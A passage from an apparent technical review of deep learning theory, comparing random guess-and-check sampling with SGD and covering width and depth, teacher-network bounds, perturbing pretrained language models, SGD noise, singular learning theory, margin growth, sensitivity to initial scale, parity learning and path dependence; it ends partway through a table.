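### Does width help?

Chiang and colleagues report that guess and check performs better as the network gets wider, but Peleg and Hein found no such improvement. They tested LeNet, a plain fully connected network and a small ResNet (a convolutional network with residual connections), each at several fractions of its normal width. For each training set size, they collected 100 networks per method that fitted the training data, and repeated this with four different sets of images. SGD became more accurate with width in every case, while guess and check stayed about the same, apart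 from a slight gain among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR-10. The share of random draws that fitted the data didn't change with width either.

Chiang and colleagues compared widths within a fixed loss bin, whereas Peleg and Hein averaged over all the accepted networks. This difference matters more because a loss bin isn't comparable across widths. The original study's normalisation in effect divides the network's output by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of the squared weights in a layer). A better divisor would be the most the network can amplify a change in its input. For a layer of n × n independent random weights with variance 1, the Frobenius norm is about n, but the largest amplification is only about 2√n. The ratio between them is about 2 for n = 16 and 8 for n = 256, and every layer contributes another such factor.

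A wide network therefore needs a larger true margin than a narrow one to fall in the same bin. The comparison may thus set the best random wide networks against ordinary narrow ones, which would make width look beneficial. Peleg and Hein also tried normalising the output by dividing it by its steepest slope with respect to the input, measured over the training and test images. Within a fixed bin of this loss, the accuracy of guess and check *fell* with width. The choice of normalisation therefore reverses the apparent effect of width in the same random networks. The plain average over all accepted networks avoids this problem, and it stays flat as width increases.

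Peleg and Hein point to the geometric margin, the distance from an image to the decision boundary, to explain why SGD improves with width. The margin grew strongly with width under SGD and only slightly under guess and check. The narrowest networks reached good test accuracy when trained on 400 images, so they do have weight settings that generalise well, but SGD doesn't find them when it has only a few images to learn from. Whether a different optimiser could is an open question, and the answer would bear on whether large networks are necessary or just suit SGD.

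### Depth, and a proof that points the other way

To vary depth, Peleg and Hein started from a LeNet at a third of its normal width and removed one layer at a time, always the largest remaining. They ran similar comparisons on the other two architectures. Guess and check consistently did worse as networks got deeper. SGD stayed level on the easy task of telling 0 from 7, but on harder pairs such as 3 and 5 it did worse with depth, as guess and check did. Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture, which seems right for the harder tasks, but on the easy ones the optimiser evidently makes some difference.

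Deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training data by chance. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper random networks compute more complex functions. But a random network that gives the same answer to every image also fails to fit two classes. Deeper networks may do this more often, which the acceptance rate alone can't rule out. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. They expect that deeper networks would also do well under guess and check with enough data, but sampling them would then take too much computation.

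Alexander and colleagues studied the question using matrix factorisation, a standard simplified model in which a product of weight matrices stands in for the network and the task is to recover a matrix from incomplete measurements. They prove that guess and check gets worse as width increases and better as depth increases.

We can see roughly why in the linear case. Each entry of a product of two random matrices is a sum over the hidden units. As the number of hidden units grows, the entries approach independent Gaussians, so in the limit, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. But when many random matrices of fixed size are multiplied, one direction comes to dominate, and the product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of each other. If a two-by-two rank-one matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 at the start of its second, the missing entry has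 to be 6. So if the target has low rank, deep random products that fit the known entries tend to get the unknown ones right.

| Work | What it compares | Greater width | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | LeNets in the same loss bin | Guess and check improves | Not compared |
| Peleg and Hein | All accepted networks, three architectures | No clear change | Guess and check worsens |
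| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Guess and check worsens | Guess and check improves |

The proof doesn't settle the dispute about image classifiers. In a wide linear factorisation, the unknown entries are unrelated to the known ones, but a wide random ReLU network still gives related outputs for similar images, so width needn't destroy its ability to generalise. For the small image tasks, Peleg and Hein's unbinned averages are the better measurement, so the evidence isn't evenly balanced. How width and depth affect rejection sampling on training sets of ordinary size remains unknown.

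### Why a typical fitting network can generalise

Under the bound from Buzaglo and colleagues in the first section, rejection sampling needs about log(1/p*)/ε examples, where p* is the probability that a random network computes the true rule. The bound is useful only if p* isn't too small. Their main contribution is an argument that p* can be surprisingly large in a big network if a much smaller network, the teacher, could have produced the labels.

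Suppose the large network, the student, has 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 units and no offsets, and every weight takes one of 16 values, including zero, with equal probability. The teacher has five hidden units. For the student to copy it, five of the student's hidden units must have the teacher's incoming weights, which fixes 500 values. The student's 1,000 outgoing weights must match the teacher's for those five units and be zero for the other 995. The remaining 99,500 incoming weights can be anything, because they feed into units that don't affect the output.

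So p* is at least 16^-1,500, and log(1/p*) is at most about 4,160. For an error below 10% with 99% confidence, the bound requires about 42,000 examples. A standard bound that counts all settings of the student's 101,000 weights would require about 2.8 million. If the student's hidden layer doubles to 2,000 units, the first bound's requirement rises to about 69,000 examples, while the standard bound's requirement doubles. A second result is that, once there is enough data, the share of fitting networks with a large error shrinks exponentially as the training set grows.

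In deeper networks, the surplus units in one layer must also have no effect on the copied units in the next, which fixes many more weights. Buzaglo and colleagues show that fewer weights have to be fixed if every unit has its own adjustable scaling factor, as in networks with batch normalisation, because setting that factor to zero turns off a surplus unit.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

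- A narrow teacher of the same depth produces every label without error.
- Weights take a limited set of values that includes exactly zero. For networks with one hidden layer, Buzaglo and colleagues also have a version with continuous weights, which requires a margin between the classes instead.
- The activation function outputs zero when its input is zero.

Madhow and Wang relax the first two assumptions. With continuous weights, a random draw almost never produces an exact zero, so they show that a neighbourhood of large student networks behaves almost like the small teacher network. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, their bound on the error after n examples is proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound is tighter when small changes to the teacher's weights barely change its outputs.

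The result also covers the case where an adversary corrupts some of the labels, which rejection sampling then has to fit along with the rest. The proof adds a part to the teacher that memorises the corrupted examples with narrow spikes and leaves its other outputs nearly unchanged. However, the guarantee is weak. With a fixed share of corrupted labels and a lot of data, the bound is roughly that share multiplied by the student's width. For 1% corruption and a width of 1,000, the bound is far above 100%, so it rules out nothing.

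These bounds grow with the student's width and depth, but because they are upper bounds, this doesn't show that rejection sampling gets worse. They also don't explain the experiments above quantitatively. A bound that requires tens of thousands of examples doesn't apply to 16 images, and nobody can run guess and check on that many examples. The theory does identify a mechanism that doesn't involve SGD: large networks contain a huge number of copies of small ones. It is an empirical question whether a small enough teacher exists for CIFAR-10, let alone for language.

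### Random guesses around pretrained weights

Random guessing becomes practical in large models if it starts from a good one. Pretraining is the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training then adapts it to particular tasks. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, replaced the second phase with guessing. They took the weights θ of a pretrained model, added independent Gaussian noise to every weight, and asked how often the change improved the model's score s on a task by at least a margin m. They call this probability the solution density:

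δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m], with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The density measurements used a σ of 0.005 and models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The effects of 1,000 random changes to each model were measured on three kinds of reasoning task: school arithmetic problems, olympiad mathematics, and Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number. Small models had few better settings nearby and the largest had many, and the density rose steadily with model size for every reported margin, including an improvement of five percentage points.

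The improvements were mostly task-specific. Gan and Isola scored 500 random weight changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry. A change that helped with one task often hurt another, and the rankings of the changes differed more between tasks in larger models.

They turned this into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make N randomly perturbed copies of the pretrained model, with a few different noise levels.
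2. Score each copy on a small set of examples from the task.
3. Keep the best K copies.
4. Answer new questions by majority vote among them.

With K = 50, RandOpt mostly matched or outperformed standard post-training methods on Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Those methods were the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO, and evolution strategies, which improve a model through repeated rounds of random changes. All had the same limit on training computation. In one Countdown experiment with a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, RandOpt used 5,000 guesses.

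Gan and Isola note that RandOpt's scores benefit from generating 50 answers to every question, which puts versions of PPO or GRPO that generate only one at a disadvantage. They also found that part of RandOpt's improvement came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning, though the same was true of some of the standard methods. They see RandOpt mainly as a way to probe the region around the pretrained weights.

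Steps 1 to 3 are a form of rejection sampling with a threshold that depends on the other draws. The prior is a narrow distribution around weights that gradient descent has already fitted to an enormous amount of text, whereas the earlier experiments used a broad prior centred on zero that contained no information about any task. Picking the best of 5,000 guesses can select an outcome with a probability of about one in 5,000, which is roughly 12 bits of information. By comparison, Scherlis and Belrose's estimate of the probability of landing near the trained Pythia 31M, a far smaller model, corresponds to more than a billion bits. Even if that number of bits is far too high, pretraining accounts for nearly all of the selection before RandOpt makes its first guess.

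In a small experiment, Gan and Isola tested how pretraining affects random guessing. They took a simple network for continuing one-dimensional curves and tried 1,000 random changes to its weights to find versions that continued a straight line correctly. Without pretraining, the changes had almost no effect on the output and no good solution was nearby. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the changes produced many different continuations, some of them good. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, so the random changes gave no further benefit.

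These results don't show that pretraining resembles rejection sampling. The volume hypothesis concerns which low-loss network a training run reaches, and RandOpt starts from a network that a run has already reached. Many good solutions could surround that network because such regions occupy most of the low-loss volume, or because gradient descent favours them out of proportion to their volume. The measured density of good solutions would be the same in either case. The failure of guessing without pretraining doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since two solutions can both be too rare under the prior to find by guessing while one still occupies much more volume than the other.

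The results are more directly relevant to post-training, where random guessing and gradient-based methods reached similar scores from the same starting point. The resulting models could still behave differently on other inputs, particularly since so many of the random changes help with one task and hurt another.

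## What the optimiser adds to the choice of solution

The posterior does not depend on the step size, batch size, update rule or stopping time of a training run, but each of these can move the optimiser distribution away from the posterior. We can calculate some of these effects exactly in small models. In real networks, the measured effects on test accuracy range from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points.

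### Steep and flat directions

Near a minimum, the loss along a given direction is often close to ½hθ², where h is the curvature. The gradient is then hθ. With very small steps, a limit known as gradient flow, the weight follows dθ/dt = −hθ, which gives

θ(t) = θ(0) e^(−ht)

If θ(0) comes from N(0, 1), the variance of θ(t) under gradient flow is e^(−2ht). The soft posterior with the same prior has a density proportional to exp(−θ²/2 − βhθ²/2), so its variance is 1/(1 + βh). At t = 1, a direction with curvature 1 has variance 0.135 under gradient flow, and setting β to 6.39 gives the posterior the same variance. For any other positive curvature, the two variances differ at this β.

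| Curvature h | Variance after gradient flow | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.819 | 0.610 |
| 1 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.000335 | 0.038 |

At curvature h = 4, the posterior's variance is about 112 times that of gradient flow. Gradient flow shrinks the variance exponentially in steep directions and hardly changes it in flat ones, while the posterior's variance falls only about as fast as 1/h.

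Scherlis and Belrose derive the same exponential shrinkage and concede that training does not sample from the posterior within a basin. They therefore prefer the basin volume hypothesis, which concerns only the choice between basins.

The mismatch disappears if the loss threshold shrinks to zero and training continues until every curved direction has converged, which is why linear regression gave exact agreement. Real runs stop earlier, when some directions are still close to their starting values, because a direction with curvature 0.001 takes a thousand times as long to converge as one with curvature 1. These slow directions have little effect on the training loss, but they may affect predictions on new inputs.

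Curvature also affects which minimum rejection sampling is likely to choose. Suppose a single weight has two zero-loss minima with curvatures 1 and 4, and the prior is equally dense at both. Around a minimum with curvature h, the width of the region below a small loss threshold is proportional to 1/√h, so the posterior gives the flatter minimum twice the probability of the sharper one. Gradient flow instead ends at whichever minimum is on the same side of the barrier as the starting point, and the curvature at a minimum doesn't determine where the barrier is.

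Gradient descent can reach different solutions from a posterior sampler whose noise is reduced to zero. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) makes this point about Langevin dynamics. Running the dynamics for an unlimited time and then reducing the noise to zero gives a limit of the posterior, while removing the noise first gives gradient flow. For training to favour solutions that occupy more volume in parameter space, flat minima must also have large basins of attraction. This is plausible, but no general theorem guarantees it.

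### Noise that depends on direction

Langevin dynamics corrects the variances within a basin by adding noise of equal strength in every direction. SGD gets its noise from the random choice of examples in each batch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* works out where this leads near a minimum. If A is the matrix of curvatures, C is the covariance of the gradient noise from a single example, η is the step size and b is the batch size, the long-run covariance Σ of the weights satisfies

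ΣA + AΣ = (η/b) C

For one direction with curvature h and noise variance s, this gives a variance of ηs/(2bh). With N training examples and a negligible prior, the posterior variance is 1/(Nh). The two variances are equal if ηs/(2b) = 1/N. A single step size can satisfy this condition in every direction only if s is the same in all of them.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, found that SGD noise was stronger in directions where the loss had higher curvature. In the fully connected layers they analysed, the noise variance in a direction was roughly proportional to h^γ, where h is the curvature in that direction and γ is between 1 and 2. The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared loss and higher for cross-entropy.

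The weights' long-run variance in a direction of curvature h is then proportional to h^(γ−1). Suppose two directions have curvatures 1 and 4, and posterior variances 1/N and 0.25/N. SGD gives them equal variances if γ = 1, and gives the steep direction four times the variance of the flat one if γ = 2. With γ = 1, even the best single step size gives both directions a variance of 0.4/N, which is too little in the flat direction and too much in the steep one. Gradient flow instead leaves too little variance in steep directions. Which error dominates can therefore depend on how long training has run.

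Multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the noise covariance, suitably scaled, corrects this and makes SGD sample from the exact posterior near the minimum. This result assumes that the noise is Gaussian and constant in the region, the steps are small, and the loss is quadratic. But a full correction matrix for a million weights has 10^12 entries, so nobody trains large networks this way. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, doesn't help, because it changes only the overall scale of the covariance.

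The assumptions are also doubtful for real networks. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) points out that treating SGD as a posterior sampler requires assuming Gaussian noise and a steady state. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes noise that pushes the weights out of sharp minima and weakens in flatter regions, and that may also produce occasional long jumps. This noise favours flat regions, as the posterior does, but there is no reason for the two effects to be equally strong.

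SGD's noise can also vanish. With squared loss, an example the network fits exactly has zero gradient, so SGD stops moving once the network fits every example exactly. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports simulations of this in networks without nonlinear units. When the labels contained no noise, the strength of the first component the network learned ended at a single value, as under gradient descent. With artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, the final values were spread out.

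### Singular learning theory

The analysis of SGD noise above also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction. In a neural network, some changes to the weights have no effect on the loss, and others have an effect much weaker than quadratic. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to extend Bayesian statistics to such models. Its central quantity comes from the volume V(c) of weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within c of the minimum:

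V(c) ~ c^λ as c → 0

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For a single weight with loss θ², the condition θ² ≤ c allows a width of 2√c, so λ = 1/2. For θ⁴ the width is 2c^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. At c = 10^-8, these widths are 0.0002 and 0.02. A minimum that is quadratic in all n directions has λ = n/2, and flatter directions lower this value. (The exact law can include a logarithmic factor, which matters less than the exponent.)

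The posterior mass near a perfect fit falls roughly as N^−λ with the number of training examples N. If two perfect fits have λ = 10 and λ = 11, the one with λ = 10 has about 10,000 times as much posterior mass nearby when N = 10,000, other things being equal. Posterior sampling therefore becomes more likely to pick a solution with low λ as N grows. Watanabe also showed that, if the loss is smooth enough and the model can represent the true rule, low-λ solutions have the lowest expected Bayesian error on new data.

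*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) listed whether SGD shares this preference as an open problem. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, analysed how noise moves the weights after the loss has reached zero. One example is the loss x⁴y², which is zero on the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Away from the point where the lines cross, the coefficient λ is 1/4 on x = 0 and 1/2 on y = 0. Weights that start on y = 0 drift towards the crossing, because the low-loss valley around them gets wider in that direction. They then move onto x = 0 and stay there.

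This would let training find low-λ solutions by moving through connected low-loss regions, without sampling all of weight space. However, Larsson assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and that the loss is a real-analytic function, which excludes ReLU networks. He also derives only a candidate for the limiting motion and leaves open whether the dynamics converge to it.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker use λ to derive their tempered posterior for SGD, with its correction for accessibility. In a region where λ is roughly constant, the steady state is proportional to

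exp(−L(w)/D)

where w is the weight setting. The temperature D measures how freely SGD moves through the region and depends on λ. The derivation assumes large batches and a small step size, and their abstract limits the claim to "vanilla SGD" and to a local steady state "if it exists".

The correction was tested on many copies of a small network trained on Moons, a two-class toy dataset. The final weights were grouped into clusters, and the share in each was compared with an approximate posterior from Langevin dynamics. Uncorrected SGD runs ended disproportionately in one cluster, but the correction brought their distribution to within a KL divergence of 0.009 of the approximate posterior. However, a length scale in the formula for D was chosen by checking how well the theory fitted the SGD runs, so this match on a toy dataset is modest evidence for the correction.

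Their measurements of movement are more informative about large networks. In ordinary diffusion, distance grows as the square root of time, which is an exponent of 0.5. The exponent was between 0.32 and 0.49 for three small language models that continued training after convergence, and 0.004 or less for three image classifiers. With an exponent of 0.004, doubling the distance would take about 10^75 times as long, so a network moving this slowly stays in the region it has already reached.

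### The margin keeps growing

A network can satisfy a constraint of zero training error whether it classifies the data correctly by a narrow or a wide margin. Gradient descent on cross-entropy distinguishes between these cases because the loss keeps falling as the outputs grow.

The simplest case is a linear classifier with two inputs and no offset. Suppose the training examples are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both from the positive class. The classifier makes no mistakes if both weights are positive, which means the weight vector points between 0° and 90°. The margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example, is largest at 45°.

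With a Gaussian prior of equal variance in both weights, rejection sampling accepts every angle between 0° and 90° with equal probability. The average margin is 0.37, out of a possible 0.71. Under gradient descent, the smaller weight always has the larger gradient because it produces the less confident prediction. The weights therefore become more equal, and their direction converges to 45° from any starting point. About 70% of posterior samples classify the new input (2, −1) as positive, while every gradient descent run eventually does.

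Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove this for any linearly separable dataset, provided the step size is small enough. The weights grow as

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t. As t grows, the first term dominates, and the direction no longer depends on the starting weights. With squared loss, by contrast, the part of the starting weights that the data don't constrain survives for ever. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) notes that deep linear networks trained with exponential loss have the same margin bias in the long run.

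The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of training steps, but the gap between the margin and its largest possible value shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million reduces the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the gap. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence can explain why further training often improves test accuracy after the training error has reached zero.

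For deep nonlinear networks, the size of the effect seems to depend on how tightly the training data restrict the solution. Margins may help explain SGD's large advantage in Peleg and Hein's 16-image test, but further training changed little in Mingard and colleagues' test with 10,000 images. The linear example suggests why. If more training examples restricted the angle to between 44° and 46°, every accepted classifier would be close to the maximum-margin one, and the optimiser's bias towards it would make little difference.

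Rejection sampling can include a margin in its loss constraint. In the example, requiring a margin of at least 0.6 restricts the angle to between 37° and 53°. But choosing a threshold that imitates a particular length of training requires information about the optimiser, which the idealisation was meant to do without.

### Step size, batch size and Adam

The formula for SGD's long-run covariance depends on the step size η and the batch size b only through their ratio, η/b. Multiplying both by four should therefore leave the noise unchanged. This is consistent with Mingard and colleagues' MNIST runs, where a larger step size offset the effect of a larger batch.

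Unlike plain SGD, Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, which speeds up progress in flat directions. For the quadratic loss above, an idealised version divides each step by the curvature. The variance then shrinks at the same rate in every direction, and at t = 1 it is 0.135 at both curvature 1 and curvature 4. The posterior variance at curvature 4 is 0.038. Adaptive steps therefore bring the weights closer to the posterior in this example, because the optimiser's variance is now 3.6 times too large instead of 112 times too small.

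Scherlis and Belrose conjecture that adaptive methods partly undo the volume bias, which favours functions that occupy a large volume of weight space. They treat Adam as an approximation to natural gradient descent, which measures a step by how much it changes the network's function rather than how far it moves the weights. Volume in weight space counts for less under this measure, so these functions would lose part of their advantage. They suggest that this is why Adam often generalises worse than SGD.

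They did not test the conjecture. The MNIST results do not clearly support it, since Adam's test error was lower than SGD's in some settings and higher in others. A direct test would compare how often Adam and SGD find functions with known volumes, using the same loss and stopping rule. Soudry and colleagues also point out that adaptive methods such as Adam do not lead to the same maximum-margin solution. Adam could generalise worse for that reason, even if it responds to volume in the same way as SGD.

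### Noise when no example repeats

Most of the experiments so far trained networks on the same examples many times, whereas large language models are often trained on each example only once. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two situations with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic set of five million images resembling CIFAR-10, and with GPT-2-small on C4, a dataset of web text. It also trained a ConvNeXt on ImageNet, using ten passes with data augmentation to imitate a single pass.

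When the data repeated, small batches often led to a lower final test loss, even if large batches made faster progress at first. In single-pass training, this advantage disappeared, and larger batches consistently gave a lower loss after the same number of steps. Small batches were still useful because each step took less compute.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether larger batches lead to a different and better kind of solution by training one network with small batches and then switching it to large ones. Its loss dropped sharply, then followed almost the same curve as that of a network trained with large batches from the start, sometimes shifted in time. They also compared the two networks' predictions at equal loss and found evidence that the functions were similar. They call the shared route the "golden path" and think that noise mainly makes SGD travel along it less efficiently.

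For a quadratic loss with constant noise, Vyas and colleagues prove that the average position of the weights under SGD is exactly their position under gradient descent. More noise only adds variance around that path, which raises the expected loss. Deep networks don't have quadratic losses, so for them the golden path is an empirical claim, and they acknowledge that it fails in some settings.

If the results of Vyas and colleagues extend to larger models, gradient noise contributes little to the inductive bias of single-pass pretraining. But this doesn't bring training any closer to rejection sampling, because a noiseless path still has the exponential shrinkage in steep directions and still goes to the minimum on its own side of a barrier. Vyas and colleagues also note that explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, still has an effect in single-pass training, so other training choices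 can matter even if the noise doesn't.

### How long the starting scale matters

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how much the trained network depends on the size of its starting weights. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 at 25 initial weight scales from 0.1 to 2.5, using five optimisers and five batch sizes. They ran each combination with ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs. Every run lasted 300 passes through the training data and began with a step size of 0.001, which then decayed. They defined initialisation memory as the difference between the highest and lowest average test accuracy across the scales.

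With plain SGD and batches of 128, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy stayed above 99.5%. Extending training to 5,000 passes barely changed this spread. Adam, its variant AdamW and a newer optimiser called Muon reduced it to between 4.0 and 4.7 percentage points. The table gives the spread in percentage points for several training recipes.

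| Training recipe | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A well-tuned SGD recipe with a step size of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation removed the dependence. Its spread was 0.0 points with batches of 128, and its test accuracy of 94.2% was the highest in the study.

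Training can preserve information about its starting point, as a model with two weights shows. If the network computes abx and the target is x, the loss is proportional to (ab − 1)². Gradient flow changes a² and b² at the same rate, so a² − b² stays constant. A run that starts at a = 2, b = 0 ends near (2.06, 0.49), and one that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at (1, 1), so the two runs learn the same function with different weights. A penalty on the squared weights makes a² − b² decay exponentially. The finite, noisy steps of SGD also change it, but much more slowly.

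Das and colleagues therefore measure forgetting by accumulated regularisation instead of by the number of passes. For plain SGD, they sum η²/b over all steps, where η is the step size and b is the batch size. With a step size of 0.001 and batches of 128, the total is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With a step size of 0.01 and batches of 16, it reaches 4.7 after 300 passes, and the spread is much smaller. For a weight penalty, they multiply its strength by the sum of the step sizes. At batches of 128, the spread fell from 17.4 points to less than one as this product rose from 0.94 to 4.7. They present these formulas as a way to organise the results, not as a theorem about deep networks.

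The large spread probably also has a simpler cause. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input to a standard range, so multiplying the weights that feed into a unit by 25 doesn't change the function. But the gradient becomes 25 times smaller while the weights are 25 times larger, so an SGD step changes the weights' direction 625 times less. Adam compensates for the small gradient, and weight decay shrinks the weights.

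The optimiser affects how much results depend on the initial weight scale, and this changes what we can conclude about the volume hypothesis. Das and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialisation. But their experiment varies only the scale of the weights, and batch normalisation should make the prior over functions nearly independent of that scale, so rejection sampling would predict almost no spread in the results. Tuned SGD fits this prediction and Adam comes close, so insensitivity to the starting scale is compatible with a strong influence of the prior. SGD with a small step size and no weight decay contradicts the prediction, with a spread of more than 26 percentage points. Peleg and Hein's SGD runs also depended on the starting scale, which makes no difference to guess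 and check. In Das and colleagues' experiment, the posterior is least accurate as a model of training in a regime that resembles gradient flow, which practitioners usually avoid because it generalises poorly.

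## Order of learning and solutions gradient descent cannot reach

Rejection sampling has no intermediate states, because each draw passes or fails as a whole. Gradient descent must move from a random start to a solution through thousands of intermediate networks, each only slightly different from the one before. A solution can therefore occupy enough weight space to dominate the posterior and still be unreachable by gradient descent, because no small step towards it lowers the loss. If several solutions are reachable, the features the network learns first may determine which one it reaches.

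### Parity functions

The parity functions in Mingard's sampling experiments depended on the first k inputs, but a parity can depend on any subset of the d input bits, so there are 2^d parities. Here, a parity outputs 1 if an even number of the chosen bits are on and −1 if an odd number are.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units on a randomly chosen parity of d input bits. The network was wide enough to express any such parity, but its accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew. At around d = 30, it did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

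The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. With squared loss, network output p(x) and target parity h(x), the gradient averaged over all inputs is

E[(p(x) − h(x)) ∇p(x)] = E[p(x) ∇p(x)] − E[h(x) ∇p(x)]

Only the second term depends on the target. For each weight, it is the correlation between h and one fixed function, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. A fixed function can't correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets: the squares of its correlations with all 2^d parities add up to at most its own mean square. The average over parities is therefore at most 1/2^d of that mean square. Adding up over the weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues:

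Var ≤ G² / 2^d

Here Var is the expected squared distance between the gradient for a random parity and the average gradient over all parities, and G² bounds the mean squared length of ∇p. For 30 bits the bound is about 9.3 × 10^-10 G², so the gradient typically differs from the average by no more than G/32,768. A batch of b examples estimates the gradient with an error of roughly G/√b. A batch would need about a billion examples, as many as there are possible inputs, for the part of the gradient that depends on the target to stand out from this noise. The bound holds for every architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help.

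Rejection sampling doesn't use gradients, so it would eventually find the parity if it has positive prior probability and there are enough data to rule out the alternatives. Suppose each weight in the network for 30 bits takes one of the 64 integer values from −32 to 31 with equal probability. Thirty hidden units are enough to compute any parity. By the copying argument from Buzaglo and colleagues, fixing 1,231 weights then guarantees the right function, so p* is at least 64^-1,231, or about 10^-2,223. Their bound gives an error below 1% with 99% confidence from about 514,000 examples, which is 0.05% of all possible inputs. Nobody could make the 10^2,223 draws this might take, but the posterior still predicts an error below 1% from that much data, and ordinary training doesn't achieve it.

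The variance bound does not prove that SGD can never learn parities. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples, whose labels contain the information that averaging hides. An earlier version, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), conjectures that gradient descent could succeed from a carefully constructed starting point. Neither caveat resolves the problem for the idealisation, which concerns ordinary training from a random start.

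### Targets with useful partial solutions

In a second experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each containing a sloping line, and trained it to predict the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. When the loss also rewarded correct answers about the individual lines, 2,500 training steps gave much better results than 20,000 steps on the parity alone. The gap grew rapidly with k, until training on the parity alone made no visible progress.

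Some targets come with such intermediate goals built in. *The staircase property* (2021) studies functions like

S_k(x) = x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 + … + x1x2⋯xk

where each input is 1 or −1, so that every term is a parity. A network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of k, and each term it learns lowers the error by 1. The first term involves a single input. Once the network computes one term, the next differs from it by only one more input. To find a parity of 10 out of 30 inputs without any hints, a learner has about 30 million subsets to choose from. With a staircase, it has at most 30 candidates at each of ten stages. *The staircase property* proves that certain networks, trained one layer at a time, learn functions of this kind in polynomial time. For a lone parity of k out of n inputs, according to *Chain-of-Sketch* (2024), the cost grows as n^k.

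A rejection sampler doesn't benefit from the staircase, because it rejects a draw even when nine of the ten terms are right. Two targets could therefore occupy equal shares of weight space even though gradient descent learns only one of them.

Text appears to contain many partial solutions. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measured how much preceding context a language model needs to predict each token nearly as well as it does with the full context. The more context a token needed, the later the models learned to predict it. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined 1,314 checkpoints from three architectures with six random seeds each. All the models went through a similar sequence, overfitting first to the frequencies of short runs of tokens and then to those of longer runs.

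This regular order of learning may favour some final solutions in every run. Comparing runs wouldn't reveal this effect, because they all share the order. Testing for it requires changing the order and seeing whether the final solutions change.

### What counts as path dependence

Training is path dependent if the final network depends on the route training took, with the final data and loss held fixed. Differences between random seeds are not enough to show path dependence, because a posterior sampler's outputs also vary. In the 27-setting example, two independent draws from the posterior compute different functions 35% of the time, although rejection sampling follows no route.

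Extreme sensitivity within a single run isn't enough to show that the rejection sampling model fails. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) copied a network early in training and changed the copy's weights by as little as 10^-7. After further training, a substantial barrier of high loss often separated the two networks. Changes made later in training had far less effect. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) studied the same kind of instability. But the changed run may just be another draw from the same distribution, like a run with a different seed.

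A proper test changes something early in training, then returns to the original data and loss. It repeats this over many seeds and compares the distribution of final networks with the distribution from unaltered training. Rejection sampling predicts no difference, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the final constraint. Some interventions do have no lasting effect. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) changed the weight of one loss term halfway through training, and the networks soon followed the same path as those trained with the final value throughout.

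Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, use the term more broadly, for several properties that they suspect go together. They say they have no proof of this and remain mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. Only some of these properties distinguish training from rejection sampling.

| Observation | Could rejection sampling produce it? |
|---|---|
| Final networks differ between seeds | Yes, because draws differ |
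| Final networks form distinct clusters | Yes, if the posterior has several peaks |
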